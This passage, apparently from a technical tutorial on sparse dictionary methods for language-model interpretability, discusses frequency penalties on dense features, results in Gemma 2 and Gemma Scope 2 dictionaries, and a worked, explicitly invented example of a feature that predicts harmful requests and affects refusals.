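Smith and colleagues also considered penalising only the squared frequencies. This would barely penalise rare features, and they expected it to push all the frequencies towards the mean, leaving few rare or frequent features. The linear term keeps the lower part of the frequency distribution close to that of an ordinary dictionary.

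Always-active features remain possible under the new penalty. Differentiating p(1 + p/p₀) gives 1 + 2p/p₀, the cost of making a feature fire slightly more often. In the earlier calculation, a feature was worth activating whenever its component s satisfied s² > λ. The condition is now

s² > λ(1 + 2p/p₀)

With p₀ = 0.1 and a frequency of 97%, the right-hand side is 20.4λ, so the component has to be larger than about 4.5√λ instead of √λ. A direction with a very large component on nearly every token can still have its own always-active feature, unless representing it another way gives a lower loss.

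Splitting a feature is one way to lower the penalty without changing what the dictionary represents. With p₀ = 0.1, a feature that fires on 50% of tokens has a penalty of 0.5 × (1 + 5) = 3.0, while ten features that each fire on 5% have a total penalty of 10 × 0.05 × (1 + 0.5) = 0.75. Both add 0.5 to L0. If the ten features have the same decoder direction as the original and each fire on a different tenth of its tokens, the reconstruction is also the same. Smith and colleagues worried that the penalty might divide an uninterpretable feature into several equally uninterpretable ones, "effectively sweeping the problem under the rug".

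Splitting would also hide a predictive signal. Suppose the always-active feature with an AUROC of 0.92 splits into ten features, each active on a random tenth of requests. Each has an AUROC of about 0.50, because most pairs of requests tie at zero, but the sum of their activations still has an AUROC of 0.92. To check for splitting, a researcher can take the decoder direction of a dense feature in an unpenalised dictionary, find all the features in the penalised one with similar decoder directions, and add up their contributions along it. If the sum is active on about half of all tokens and closely follows the original feature, the penalty has only split that feature.

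The dictionary could also blend the dense component into unrelated features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso showed that an L0 set too low makes a dictionary mix quantities that occur together. They didn't study frequency penalties, but a penalty that prevents the dictionary from keeping a separate position feature could similarly tilt many other features slightly towards position. A rise in the average similarity between decoder directions would be a warning sign.

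### What the penalty did in Gemma 2 9B

Smith and colleagues tested the penalty with p₀ set to 0.1 and 0.01. They trained dictionaries of about 131,000 features from scratch on layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, using instruction data, and compared them with standard JumpReLU, Gated and TopK dictionaries.

The penalty removed most features that were active more than 10% of the time and had no noticeable effect on the rest of the frequency histogram, particularly with p₀ = 0.1. At the same L0, reconstruction was slightly worse than in the standard JumpReLU dictionaries but still compared favourably with the Gated and TopK ones.

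When every feature counted equally, the standard and penalised JumpReLU dictionaries both scored slightly below the others for interpretability. When features were weighted by frequency, the penalised dictionaries tended to beat the standard JumpReLU ones, though Gated dictionaries did best at low L0. Smith and colleagues couldn't explain why the penalised dictionaries became more interpretable as L0 rose beyond a certain point.

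The frequency-weighted score helps to judge whether dense features were only split into equally uninterpretable parts. If a feature that fires 50% of the time becomes ten that each fire 5% of the time, with the same score, the total weight and the weighted average don't change. A higher average therefore suggests that more than this happened. But a part can score higher just because it fires in a narrower range of text, which is easier to describe. A commenter in the discussion of the method raised the possibility that splitting a dense subspace could improve interpretability scores while moving the dictionary further from the model's own features.

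### Whether the penalty removes real structure

One of the researchers replied that something like this was "pretty plausible". Another said they had shared the penalty as a proof of concept for others to build on and didn't claim it was better than standard training. They had not tested the dictionaries on tasks such as probing or steering. They also thought some frequent features might be pathological and others legitimate, in which case a penalty on frequency alone couldn't distinguish them.

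Sun and colleagues later made the objection more strongly, arguing that their findings challenge attempts to remove dense features with ad hoc penalties. Senthooran Rajamanoharan, who helped develop the penalty, also co-wrote the paper with Sun.

The retraining experiment only partly supports the objection. It links dense features to particular directions in the activations, but it doesn't show that a penalised dictionary loses those directions, because other features could represent them.

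A direct test would compare how well penalised and unpenalised dictionaries with the same L0 on the same activations predict known dense quantities, such as position or output entropy, first from the whole reconstruction and then from the best single feature. If the penalised dictionary's reconstruction predicts them less well, the penalty has discarded information. If only its single-feature score is lower, the information is still there but spread across features.

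### Gemma Scope 2

In December 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) announced Gemma Scope 2, a collection of dictionaries for the Gemma 3 models, and these do use a frequency penalty. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2 Technical Paper*, describe two penalties. The main one is

λ (2/L0*) (‖f(x)‖₀ − L0*)²

where ‖f(x)‖₀ is the number of features active on a token and L0* is the target. This is quadratic too, but in the number of active features per token, so it doesn't depend on which features they are. A second penalty adapts the earlier method to act specifically on frequent features.

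McDougall and colleagues used an aggressive version of the second penalty to eliminate every feature with a frequency above 10%. They measured frequencies in the residual-stream dictionaries on 50,000 texts of 1,024 tokens each, excluding special tokens. The texts resembled Gemma 3's pretraining data, so the result doesn't rule out features that are always active on chat prompts.

The lack of dense features in these dictionaries is no evidence that Gemma 3 lacks always-active quantities, because the penalty would have discouraged a separate feature for such a quantity even if the model used it on every token. In the dictionaries for the 1-billion-parameter model, interpretability still fell slightly as frequency rose, so removing features above 10% frequency didn't remove the trend.

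Sun and colleagues propose an alternative, which is to reserve part of the dictionary for dense subspaces. Gemma Scope 2 has something similar in some of its transcoders, which add a direct linear path from input to output:

ŷ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec + W_skip x

The matrix W_skip acts on every token and doesn't count towards L0. McDougall and colleagues added it to model the linear part of an MLP's behaviour without using any features. It improved reconstruction at a given L0. On one example prompt, it also reduced the number of features needed to account for a given share of the influence on the output.

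The disadvantage is that no one labels the contents of W_skip. If information about harmful requests passes through this linear path, that information won't show up as a feature. Most of the transcoders come in versions with and without the linear path, so researchers could test whether it replaces dense features.

### A report on one feature

The next table completes the earlier table's record of the invented feature D, adding invented results for how well D predicts harmful requests. D's score for each request is its mean activation over the tokens.

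| What to state | Result for feature D |
|---|---|
| Firing frequency, web text and chat | 96% and 97% of tokens |
| Frequency on harmful and harmless requests | 98% and 96% of tokens |
| AUROC from firing alone | 0.51 |
| AUROC from strength, on new examples | 0.84 |
| Same, matched for length, position and format | 0.80 |
| Highest AUROC in 1,000 label shuffles | 0.61 |
| Best random direction | 0.70 |
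| Linear probe | 0.99 |
| Rank with no filter, and with a 90% filter | First, and excluded |
| Antipodal partner | None found |
| Closest feature after retraining | Correlation of 0.71 |
| Probe on the dense subspace, both dictionaries | 0.94 and 0.94 |
| Refusals of harmful requests, normally | 90% |
| After replacing the feature with its mean | 87% |
| After a swap with a matched harmless request | 84% |
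| After a swap with another harmful request | 90% |
| After an equal change along other dense features | 88% |
| Side effect of the matched swap | Answers 15% longer |

Each pattern of results supports a different claim:

| Results | Strongest wording |
|---|---|
| A high score only on the examples used to choose the feature | "A candidate for testing" |
| The score holds on new examples | "Its strength predicts the label in these data" |
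| It also holds after matching for likely confounds | "A probe direction for harmful requests" |
| Swaps have no detectable effect | "Predictive, with no effect found at the strengths tested" |
| Swaps change refusals but also change other outputs | "A direction that affects refusals, among other things" |
| The effect is specific, but only the subspace survives retraining | "Part of a reproducible subspace that affects refusals" |
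| The effect is specific and repeats across many prompts, and the feature survives retraining | "Evidence for a mechanistic unit in this model" |

Feature D passes the tests of prediction. The matched swap lowers refusals by 6 percentage points, compared with 2 for an equal change along other dense features, so the effect isn't only due to the size of the change. But the swap also makes answers longer. After retraining, the dense subspace that contains Feature D predicts harmful requests equally well, but the closest single feature in the second dictionary is only a partial match. It is therefore fair to describe Feature D as a probe direction for harmful requests in these data.
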